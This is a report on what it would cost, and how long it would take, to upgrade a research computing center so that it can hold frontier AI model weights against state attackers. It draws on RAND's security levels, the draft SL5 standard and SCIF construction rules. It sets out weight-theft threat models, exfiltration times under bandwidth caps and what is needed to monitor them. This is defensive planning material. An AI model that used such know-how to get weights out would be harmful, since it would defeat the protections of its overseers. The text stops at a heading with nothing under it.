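# Cost and timeline of upgrading a research computing center to withstand state-level attackers

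## What it means to withstand a state-level attacker

A research computing center, usually at a university or a national laboratory, runs large shared computers for many scientific users. Because these centers already operate large computers and answer to no single company, some people have suggested them as neutral hosts for the most capable AI models. A host would hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the best-resourced intelligence services would have good reason to try to steal them. The cost and timeline of upgrading a center to withstand these services are open questions, and nobody appears to have published a full price. Any estimate depends on how the centers run today and on what "withstand" means.

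### An ordinary center

The center at the University of California, Riverside, a fair example, supports more than 150 research groups and over 800 active users, for teaching as well as research, according to UC Riverside's *High-Performance Computing Center (HPCC)*. Users at a center like this connect remotely to a few login nodes, the computers that face the outside network, and use them to queue jobs for the compute nodes, which run them. UC Irvine's *Specs* page listed three login nodes and 216 compute nodes in March 2023. That cluster started in June 2020 with 4,000 processor cores and had since grown to 9,400, partly because individual faculty members bought nodes and added them.

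A small staff keeps all this running, and at some universities graduate assistants help. Purdue University's *Community Clusters* page says central administrators will handle security patches, attempted hacks, system upgrades and hardware repair for researchers. The machines have short service lives. Under the University of Iowa's *HPC Model*, the university buys compute nodes with a five-year warranty and runs them for at most seven years, the last two on a best-effort basis. Purdue chose six years, according to *Community Cluster Life Cycles Extended to 6 Years*.

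*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a research computer into four zones: access, management, computing and storage. It finds that an AI data center has the same four zones, but that its access zone carries more risk because it also handles requests to the model and exchanges data with outside systems. According to NIST, research computers are already hard to secure because of their size, performance requirements, shared resources and constantly changing systems. They also differ so much that centers cannot easily borrow each other's solutions, a problem that NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) aimed to ease. NIST's security guidance for them starts from its "moderate" baseline, the middle one of three for federal systems, and tailors 60 controls to research computing.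 This guidance gives a reasonable picture of good ordinary security at such a center, but withstanding a state-level attacker requires much more.

### Why the weights are a target

The standard account of why model weights are worth stealing is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a US policy research organization. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, large datasets and much unpublished know-how. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids all this and needs only the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights, and computers to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the copy.

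Weights are also easier to guard than an AI developer's other valuable assets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and copying them out can take years if outgoing bandwidth is low enough. But research centers have spent decades increasing their outgoing bandwidth because scientists need to move large datasets.

States have a motive to steal the most capable models beyond saving on training costs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, mainly concerns a laboratory whose models are close to automating AI research. A state that stole such a model might use it to build the next one.

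### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

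| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, and also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, in a variety of professions | A year | $10 million |
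| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) assumes the attacker in the bottom row of the table, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure and access that took decades to develop. The budget does not include the cost of developing that infrastructure and access. RAND points out that a state that already has a stock of undisclosed software flaws and intercepted cables pays little extra to use them again, so the price of an attack on the open market does not show whether a system is safe.

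The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A center that holds one of the world's best AI models might face a fifth-class operation, but one that simulates weather probably never will. The definition of SL5 is also weaker than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" fifth-class operations.

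RAND and its experts listed 38 methods of attack and rated how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each one, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (above 80 percent). The ratings assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic protection. Success means that the method brings the attacker closer to the weights, though one method alone may not be enough to steal them. Getting an agent hired, which RAND calls candidate placement, scores 1 for a crime syndicate, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Bribery scores 4 even for the syndicate. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts differed most about the strongest attackers. Still, the scores are directly relevant to a university, which takes in new students and visiting researchers every year and gives many of them accounts.

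The headcounts may be out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI available in April 2026 had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than a year earlier, even to people without expertise. A team of ten can presumably now do some of what once took a hundred. The change matters more for breaking into software than for placing an agent or tampering with a shipment, where the state keeps its advantage.

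### What RAND asked for at the top level

RAND wrote a benchmark for each security level based on interviews with about 30 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. Each benchmark lists minimum measures and is meant for calibration, not as a standard or a test to pass. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

At SL5 the operator keeps the weights on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the outside world. RAND allows exceptions only for uses critical to production, and everyone else works on site. Data may leave only rarely, after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. It leaves in encrypted form, on media that hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and the monthly total may not exceed 50 gigabytes. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to leak. But RAND advises defenders setting such limits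 to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. On that assumption the same model could leave in two months, so most of the protection has to come from the reviewers.

As an alternative, RAND proposed tamperproof hardware modules that could run a model but could not output its weights. RAND knew of no existing implementation.

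Physical protection resembles that of a military site. Several armed guards watch the area at all times. Nobody, however trusted, may be alone with the system, a rule known as two-person integrity. Staff regularly inspect every device on the isolated network, for example weekly, for drill holes, hidden bugs and swapped cables. They also remove or physically disable cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and USB ports, because an attacker could turn them back on if they were only disabled in software.

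RAND then asks for protection equal to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the most closely held US intelligence. The government keeps this material in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that meets an intelligence directive called ICD 705. If the risk calls for it, the SCIF also has TEMPEST protection, meaning shielding and filtering that stop equipment from leaking information through radio, power lines or sound. Anyone who works with the material holds a security clearance, meaning the government has investigated them and found that they may have access to it.

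Suppliers face similar restrictions. Software must come from the operator's own programmers or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, which should also recommend any hardware the operator does not develop itself. Supply-chain assurance means checking that nobody tampered with a product before delivery. The software requirement would seriously disrupt a research center. RAND thought that popular machine-learning software would probably fail even the strict review required at SL4, because it depends on so many other packages. Scientific users also routinely install additional packages.

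The last item on RAND's list is eight independent security layers, up from four at SL4 and two at SL3. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system as failed. The reasoning is that a top-tier state will find previously unknown software flaws at a steady pace, so some layers will certainly fail.

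By SL4, the security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with state-level attackers. An outside team with a track record against foreign intelligence services carries out red-teaming (authorized attacks to find weaknesses). SL5 adds a group that searches full time for undiscovered flaws. From SL3 upward, RAND would let no more than 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network and no more than 20 make copies. Riverside's 800 users could still send questions to a hosted model, but they could not share a machine with it the way they share one now. In practice, upgrading a center to SL5 would mean building a closed facility inside or beside the open one.

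### Whether any of it would hold

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revises that judgment for one kind of facility, concluding that a center that only runs finished models could be built today with proven technology. The levels are also on their way to becoming standards. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and one on the task force's work for SL5.

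The experts behind the 2024 benchmark largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, most of the money spent beyond SL3 is wasted, while if the second is right, all of that spending can at best delay such an operation.

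The public record counts against the first group. RAND lists severe breaches at organizations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear program, Google and Microsoft. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The second group is harder to answer, because a successful defense leaves little evidence and nobody has run a full SL5 facility against a real top-tier state attacker. A cautious reading is that SL5 measures raise the cost and risk of theft, but nobody has measured by how much.

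A narrower dispute, over whether shielded rooms, soundproofing and similar measures are needed, affects the price more directly. In 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about protecting AI research ideas, which are harder to contain than weights. Some of those with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. Intelligence veterans have seen attacks that others have not, but they have also spent their careers in buildings where nobody had to justify the shielding. An estimate should list the cost of shielding separately so that readers who agree with the skeptics can subtract it.

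### How to count the cost

A center pays some costs once, such as construction, shielding and the first round of hardware checks. It pays others every year, such as guards, cleared staff, monitoring and red-teaming. The security premium is the cost of a protected center minus the cost of the same center with ordinary security. Over a given period, it equals the extra one-off cost plus the extra annual cost times the number of years. If a center spent an extra $10 million on construction and an extra $4 million a year on people, the premium over a five-year machine life would be $30 million, two-thirds of it recurring. Hardware checks fall between the two kinds of cost, because a center must repeat them whenever it replaces its computer, every five to seven years.

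Scientists will also get less done if they must travel to a guarded room, leave their phones outside and wait for approval to take out a result. RAND's experts argued most about measures that slow work in this way. The premium doesn't include the lost working time because no one is billed for it.

A retrofit adds protection to an existing building or machine, while a new build includes it from the start. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that including security features from the start is simpler, cheaper and sometimes the only option. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a center cannot retrofit SL5 capabilities at short notice. For a research center, the distinction matters mostly for the building, because the center replaces its computers every few years and can write new requirements into the purchase.

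Accreditation is a formal decision by an authority that a facility or system may hold protected information, whereas security depends on whether the attacker fails. RAND calls for protection equivalent to TS/SCI but adds that "Accreditation by the government is not necessary," and the draft SL5 standard allows the organization's own chief security officer or site manager to act as the accreditation authority. A center could therefore in principle reach SL5 without government accreditation. Accreditation also doesn't guarantee security, since RAND's list of breaches includes US intelligence agencies that had plenty of accredited rooms. The price of an accredited SCIF covers only one item on the SL5 list, and a center would still need trusted suppliers, a security team and the rest of the eight layers.

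## The draft Security Level 5 standard and its lead times

To price SL5, a center needs a list of what to build and buy. The draft SL5 standard is the closest thing to one, but it gives no costs. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated the web edition on June 4. The web edition is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls (individual security requirements) in ten groups.

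### Why the draft covers only part of SL5

The task force behind the draft started in March 2025 and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Lisa Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the non-profit's chief executive, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators do the technical work, and a group of industry security leaders advises on direction. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, though this does not imply their endorsement. The list of people thanked, which was incomplete when the draft came out, includes nobody with a university or national-laboratory affiliation. The rules therefore suit a company that develops its own models,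 and a research center has to adapt them.

The draft covers only what an operator must start years before it is needed: buildings, hardware purchases, and organizational capabilities such as staff vetting. For these, it gives only the differences from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems.

The complete SL5 standard will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's level for cloud systems that hold secret information. A research center that follows NIST's guidance for research computing starts from the much lower "moderate" baseline, so it would have to pay both to reach Impact Level 6 and to go beyond it. The 43 controls describe only part of the work beyond Impact Level 6, so a center that priced them alone would underestimate the total cost.

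### How the network works

The outermost part of the design is the air-gapped SL5 Network. All its machines and terminals are in "Red Zones," rooms built to SCIF construction rules. The network may span several sites. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of a San Francisco office, since engineers at AI companies do not want to move near the data center.

The SL5 Network contains smaller networks called Weight Enclaves. These include only the systems that need to read the weights directly, such as those used to train, fine-tune or run a model, or to study its internal workings. Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network cable may directly connect two enclaves. Researchers elsewhere on the SL5 Network send the model questions and receive answers through an interface that does not release the weights.

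An enclave runs only approved code. Somebody must test each program and sign it cryptographically before it enters, and the AI chips check the signature before they run it. An attacker who controls the host computer could still leak data by chaining together several permitted operations. To prevent this, the draft suggests that the chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or that the operator could allow only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole. Current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent such chaining.

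Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two." Each encryptor needs a matching device at the other end, so one link needs at least four encryptors. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also run through hardened or alarmed conduit, even when encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

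A research center that keeps the whole SL5 Network in one building needs no encrypted links between sites, which gives it an advantage over an AI company with offices in several cities. It would lose that advantage if a department across campus had its own terminal, because the terminal would need another Red Zone and another protected link.

### What the bandwidth cap achieves

The last barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which holds even if an attacker has taken over the software undetected. The time a file takes to leave, in seconds, is its size in bytes times eight, divided by the link's speed in bits per second.

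The draft leaves the choice of link speed to the operator, who should base it on the size of the model and the expected attacker. At 1 megabit per second, for example, a 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to transfer. The table compares this with a fast ordinary link and with the monthly limit of 50 gigabytes in RAND's 2024 benchmark. The last column applies RAND's tenfold margin for compressed copies.

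| Outgoing limit | Full 2-terabyte copy | Compressed 200-gigabyte copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 50 gigabytes per month (about 0.15 megabits per second) | 40 months | 4 months |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole link. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief who used only a tenth of the link to avoid attention would need about five years to copy the full model, which would be obsolete by then. But a compressed copy would take only about six months at the same rate, and a top-priority state operation can last years. The cap mainly gives defenders time to notice a theft, so it does little to prevent one unless people watch the link. Thiergart and colleagues ask for traffic accounting and for monitoring to detect data hidden inside legitimate output.

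The cap leaves ample bandwidth for text. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words every second. If all 800 of Riverside's users queried a model at once, each would still get about 26 words a second, several times faster than people read. The draft also suggests ways to save capacity, such as deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. The cap is far more restrictive for large scientific outputs. A terabyte of results would take 93 days to leave, so any system that produces or consumes that much data has to move inside the enclave, where every program needs a signature. The limiter itself is presumably cheap, and most of its cost comes from moving these systems.

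The cap protects weights only because they are so much larger than the answers a model gives. It does not protect research ideas, which Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, says can be "just a couple lines of code." It also does little against distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and trains a cheaper imitation on them, because a link of 1 megabit per second can carry almost 11 gigabytes of answers a day. Guo and Tomlinson list distillation among the threats to AI data centers.

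### Six months, after years of preparation

The task force wants US AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology gives a range of three to six months for activation.

Six months is too short for most of what SL5 requires. Chip makers have to design the security features into a chip before manufacturing starts, and Thiergart and colleagues expect this to take years. Construction also has a long lead time, and staff need vetting before they may enter a Red Zone without an escort. A center can therefore activate SL5 within six months only if the buildings, chips and staff are already in place. A center that wants this option has to pay for nearly everything before it knows whether it will need SL5. It could use the rooms for ordinary computing in the meantime, but would still have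 to maintain them and keep the vetted staff on the payroll.

The 2028/2029 date is a goal, not a forecast. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the aim was to be ready within three years and the effort was probably already about three years late. The institute expects that, by default, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

Informal estimates of AI companies' security also suggest slow progress. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, put most of them between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. These are guesses by different people without a common test, but they suggest that companies have gained no more than one level in two years and have yet to reach the two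 hardest, SL4 and SL5.

The target date, one to three years after December 2026, fits badly with a research center's purchasing cycle. A center that bought a computer in 2025 and keeps it for the usual five to seven years would not replace it until 2030 at the earliest. To be ready in time, it would have to buy a separate machine for the protected side, with whatever security features chips have by then.

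Forum posts often repeat a different figure, that SL5 will take five years. One source is Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), the write-up of his February 2024 talk. He said RAND, whose full report had not yet come out, had suggested that some of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years, but that he did not know enough to say whether this was true. An automatically generated summary under the post left out both his doubt and the word "some."

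The figure is a secondhand upper estimate of research time and is irrelevant to how long construction takes. It also predates RAND's 2026 conclusion that proven technology is enough for a center that only runs finished models. An estimate for a research center should leave out both this figure and Ladish's guess that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, which he described as not well calibrated.

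How long the research takes also depends on how much effort goes into it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the level faster. Nevo helped define SL5 as first author of RAND's 2024 report.

### Which rules would stop ordinary research

The SL5 Network has no outside connection, so its users would lose the remote command lines, web portals, data transfer and visualization that Guo and Tomlinson describe on ordinary research computers.

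Here the draft is stricter than RAND's benchmark, which allows a connection if production depends on it. Under the draft, a chemist must go to a terminal in a Red Zone to ask a hosted model a question. Two-person integrity applies there, and anyone outside the highest vetting tier needs an escort throughout the visit. Suppose Riverside's 800 users each spent two hours a week at a terminal, and one escort could watch four of them at once. The center would need 400 escort hours a week, or ten full-time escorts. The draft sets no such ratio, but a staffing need on that scale would lead a center either to restrict access to a small group or to look for a safe way to let questions in from outside. In 2025, Thiergart herself listed as an open problem whether a model could keep answering users at SL5 at all.

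The ban on interactive coding in the enclaves affects far fewer people. RAND argued that most uses of a model do not need flexible access to its full weights, and the ban would not affect people who only ask a model questions or build experiments on its answers. It would slow down researchers who study a model's internals, because they typically run a few lines of code, look at the result and change the next line. In an enclave, each change has to be tested and signed first, and the draft does not say how long that may take. If it took a day, work that now takes an afternoon could take weeks.

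Researchers could partly avoid this by developing a method on a less dangerous model, which the draft allows outside the enclaves, and submitting only the finished program for signing. The draft also lets code run on the wider SL5 Network without full review, as long as it is confined to an environment with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues included this mainly for AI models that run their own experiments, but human researchers could presumably use it too.

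Screening incoming data is a further obstacle. All incoming text, images, code and tables of measurements are held in a physically separate staging area while software checks them for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model. People then review all or a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. Screening would therefore delay a center's work while protecting it only partially, and the center would probably need tools for scientific file formats that AI companies seldom use.

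These rules need not affect work that doesn't involve the protected model. A weather simulation, for example, can stay on the open cluster with the same software and users. The number of scientists who can use the closed side depends more on the air gap and the Red Zones than on the coding ban. How much everyone else loses depends on how much space, power and staff time moves to the closed side.

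### What the open questions do to the price

Several of the draft's open questions could change the cost of a center considerably.

| Open question | Cheaper answer | More expensive answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far must an enclave stand from other systems? | Separate racks | A separate building |
| How much shielding do the racks need? | A reduced specification | 100 decibels, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz |
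| Which threats must the building resist? | Theft of weights and encryption keys | Also sabotage, theft of research ideas and AI models that act on their own |
| May Red Zones at different sites share power, cooling and fire suppression? | Yes | No, each needs its own |
| Is private vetting of staff good enough? | Yes | No, the government has to take part |

The more expensive shielding option, a reduction of 100 decibels, lets out only one ten-billionth of a signal's power. A research center has a good case for the cheaper option on which threats the building must resist. If it only hosts a finished model, it has fewer research ideas to protect than the company that trained the model, though sabotage would still matter if many scientists relied on the model's answers. Until the task force settles these points, a cost estimate has to be a range, and much of the spread will probably come from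 the difference between separate racks and a separate building.

Other standards do not yet narrow the range. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that established standards for AI data center security are lacking. Their own draft, NIST SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a parallel project, and these include most of the items with long lead times. They note that some high-security centers can limit the speed of traffic in and out, which supports the idea behind the SL5 cap, but they also give no figure. Public comment on the draft closed on September 25, 2026.

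*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explains why existing standards fit AI data centers poorly. Conventional defenses inspect traffic at the edge of a network, but most AI training traffic flows between chips inside it, at speeds where inspection may be infeasible. Training runs also save frequent checkpoints to recover from failures, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. Outside classified settings, commonly used standards rarely cover leaks through radio signals or power lines. As a result, operators treat the site like an ordinary data center or improvise their own rules.

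The analysis covers only centers with one owner and one user organization. A university center with hundreds of research groups fits the standards' assumptions even less well. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's high-impact controls and adding rules for AI, which is broadly what the SL5 task force is doing. Because both start from these controls, a center's work toward them is unlikely to be wasted, whichever AI rules come later.

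More than one security standard for AI data centers is in development. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* presents its July 2026 workshop as part of that work. Besides the SL3 and SL5 talks, the workshop agenda lists a framework from NIST's AI center and "AI705," the task force's adaptation of the SCIF building rules. Research institutions are also represented, with speakers from the University of Florida, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Bristol.

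There is also no agreed body outside government to decide whether a center has met the standard. Thiergart and colleagues would let a center certify itself, but they ask in an appendix whether this gives meaningful assurance. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four arrangements: a government regulator, an authorization for companies that sell to federal agencies, an industry certification body, and self-regulation with government help. They rate only the regulator as offering high security, including against states, and they expect it to place the heaviest burden on industry.

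Political pressure for more government involvement is growing. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) recommends that the federal government treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector, including its data centers, as critical infrastructure under the US cybersecurity agency CISA (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026). The designation would open up federal resources, but choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

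A center that has to sign a construction contract before any of this is settled risks certifying its own rooms now and having a government inspector reject them later. It could reduce that risk by building to the full SCIF rules from the start, but it would then pay for features that the final SL5 standard may not require.

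## What secure rooms for classified work cost and how long they take

The draft SL5 standard takes its building rules from ICD 705, so the cost of a SCIF is the best available guide to the cost of a Red Zone. The rules are public and detailed, but few prices have been published, so a center has to base its estimate on those few.

### What the rules require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, in May 2010. Builders work from a longer document, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). A SCIF needs an unbroken perimeter on all six sides, so its walls run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, past any raised floor or false ceiling. The standard wall has three layers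 of gypsum board on studs, with insulation inside and sealant along the edges. The materials are ordinary, and much of the extra cost comes from leaving no gaps and proving it to an inspector.

The wall and alarm requirements depend on how staff store secret material. In closed storage, they lock everything in approved safes before they leave. Staff can't lock a running supercomputer in a safe, so a machine hall would count as open storage. That normally means adding steel mesh or plywood to the wall and having someone respond to an alarm within five minutes, which probably requires paying for guards on or beside the site. If the SCIF is inside a fenced compound or a building with its own access controls, the standard wall is enough and the response limit rises to 15 minutes. Many research centers could meet this condition cheaply, though Thiergart and colleagues mention only the five-minute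 limit for open storage.

The perimeter must also muffle loud speech enough that nobody outside can understand it, and rooms with speakerphones or video calls need a higher soundproofing rating. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) recommends buying doors and walls with a better factory rating than the room needs, because performance depends partly on installation. Such doors are heavy and need structural steel around them. The soundproofing is meant to prevent accidental overhearing, not deliberate interception, so protecting against a state's microphones would require further measures.

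Every opening in a secure room's perimeter adds work. Designers should avoid windows, and any that remain must stay shut and block both sight and sound. Vents larger than 96 square inches generally need steel bars or a grille, plus an inspection hatch. Metal pipes and ducts can carry signals out of the room, so builders ground them or insert a non-conductive section. The Department of Defense advises designers to keep cables carrying unencrypted data inside the perimeter, because outside it they need protected conduit that staff must keep inspecting. ICD 705 recommends an entry vestibule where practical, while the SL5 draft requires one with interlocking doors at every Red Zone entrance. These vestibules add cost and take up floor space.

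TEMPEST shielding is the most disputed item. A certified specialist reviews each project and recommends measures. Under the Pentagon's 2023 criteria, expensive measures need the accrediting official's approval, and SCIFs on US military bases normally only have to keep secret and non-secret equipment apart. A SCIF may need more if it is off base or shares a wall with a non-government neighbor, and both conditions are common on a campus.

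The rules have since become stricter. According to Adamo Security, a SCIF builder, the Navy ordered shielding for all its new and renovated SCIFs in July 2023. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, describe a 2025 update to ICD 705 that requires radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors of SCIFs generally. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) gives the target as 40 decibels, meaning the shielding lets out one ten-thousandth of a signal's power, and says an outside firm must test it. The stricter rack option in the SL5 draft is 100 decibels, which would let out one-millionth as much, so an accredited SCIF would not automatically meet the draft.

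Accounts of the 2025 change differ. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) describes it as a January 2025 memorandum that gave all US SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705, rather than a new version of the directive. In May 2026 the government dropped its demand for written compliance plans but kept the security requirements, according to the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield. Some specialists think officials require too much shielding. According to a commentary from AFCEA, a military communications association, officials cause "valueless and exponential cost growth" by chasing every vulnerability, when under ICD 705 they are supposed to weigh the risk at each site.

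### Why a machine hall is harder to enclose

An office SCIF needs some power, a few air ducts and a sprinkler pipe. A computing hall that draws 20 megawatts turns nearly all of that power into heat. If the cooling water warms by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through, the hall needs about 480 liters of water a second. That takes a supply pipe and a return pipe, each roughly half a meter wide, or many smaller ones. Each metal pipe has to pass through the shield without leaving a gap or carrying a signal out. One advantage of liquid cooling is that water removes far more heat than air through an opening of the same size.

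Power is harder to handle because the TEMPEST review may call for filters on lines that carry a large current. At 480 volts, a common voltage for large US buildings, 20 megawatts is about 24,000 amperes. The center could instead bring power in at 13,800 volts, which cuts the current to under 900 amperes, and put the transformers and backup batteries inside the perimeter. The Department of Defense notes that an uninterruptible power supply inside the perimeter may remove the need for filters, but it also advises keeping utilities and building support spaces outside secure areas. Putting the equipment inside enlarges the secure area, and every electrician then needs clearance or an escort.

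The same criteria ban cameras inside the perimeter, so the center could not monitor its machines by video. It could save a little on soundproofing, because the criteria relax some acoustic requirements in areas where nobody discusses classified information. They allow a roll-up door for delivering racks only in those areas.

### What the published prices cover

*Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Area Development, puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. This range does not separate fitting out an existing room from constructing a new building, and the figures predate the new shielding rules taking effect.

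Few prices for individual rooms are available, probably because the Pentagon treats a SCIF's location as controlled information and keeps drawings that identify one out of public documents. Legislators also seem to have been unsure of the total cost of the new rules, since *Public Law 119-60* (2025) included a section on estimating the cost of compliance with ICD 705.

One campus project with a confirmed SCIF is the Madera Cyber Innovation Center at the US Air Force Academy. The building has three stories and 48,000 square feet (DVIDS, *Madera Cyber Innovation Center opens with ribbon cutting ceremony*). Government Technology reports that it was funded with $38 million in donations and $30 million in military construction money. It opened in April 2025 after what Stars and Stripes (2025) called a 10-year journey, part of which was presumably spent raising money from its 1,199 donors. No accreditation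 date for the SCIF appears to be public.

Three university projects for security-related research can serve as comparisons, although none of their prices should be taken as the price of a SCIF. The University of Alabama in Huntsville is converting 45,000 square feet for cybersecurity research, and its trustees approved a revised budget of $47,660,500. The University of Texas at San Antonio says it built a center for national security and data science. Business Alabama's *Auburn University opens Applied Research Institute in Huntsville* describes a laboratory for space electronics that Auburn opened.

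| Building | Area (sq ft) | Price | Price per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Academy, with a SCIF | 48,000 | $68 million | $1,417 |
| Alabama in Huntsville, renovation | 45,000 before the revision | $47.7 million | About $1,059 |
| Auburn, Huntsville | 50,000 | $30 million | $600 |
| Texas at San Antonio | 167,000 | $91.8 million | $550 |

The SCIF alone does not explain the academy's higher price. If it took up 5,000 square feet and cost an extra $1,000 per square foot, it would raise the building's average by only $104 per square foot. Location, laboratories and equipment could easily explain the rest.

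An expired budgeting tool, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), offers a better way to isolate the security premium. It calculates the premium by multiplying the price per square foot of an ordinary office by a sum of factors. For a shielded SCIF of 5,000 to 50,000 square feet in the United States, the construction factors total 1.5, made up of 0.4 for size, 1.0 for shielding and 0.1 for labor. Security labor during the project adds another 1.0. The center would therefore pay 2.5 times the price of an ordinary office for protection, on top of the price of the office itself.

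| SCIF area | Added cost without shielding | Added cost with shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 sq ft | 2.0 times an ordinary office | 2.8 times |
| 5,000 to 50,000 sq ft | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 50,000 sq ft or more | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

These sums use the lowest of the model's three risk ratings, as the Corps did in its US example; the highest would add 0.4. That example was an unshielded SCIF of 7,500 square feet inside a brigade headquarters. The added construction came to $1.5 million, and the labor to keep the site secure came to $1.7 million. Small rooms cost more per square foot because a secure front door, an alarm system and project management cost about the same whatever the room's size, according to the contractor Strategic Solutions Unlimited.

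The 2012 dollar figures are out of date, but the ratios can be applied to a current office price. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Average Construction Costs* (2026) gives $666 per square foot for new university offices, which is on the high side because it is the average plus one standard deviation. At that price, protection with shielding would add $1,665 per square foot, including $533 for the shielding, and bring the total to about $2,330.

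This is more than twice the top of Area Development's range. Part of the gap comes from the high Texas baseline, and builders' quotes may well omit security labor or the building shell. A reasonable planning range for shielded office space is $1,000 to $2,330 per square foot. A center that built 10,000 square feet would pay $10 million to $23 million. Ordinary offices of that size would cost $6.7 million, so security would add about $3 million to $17 million. The Corps' model has no factor for heavy power or cooling, so a machine hall of the same size would cost more.

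### Retrofit or new building
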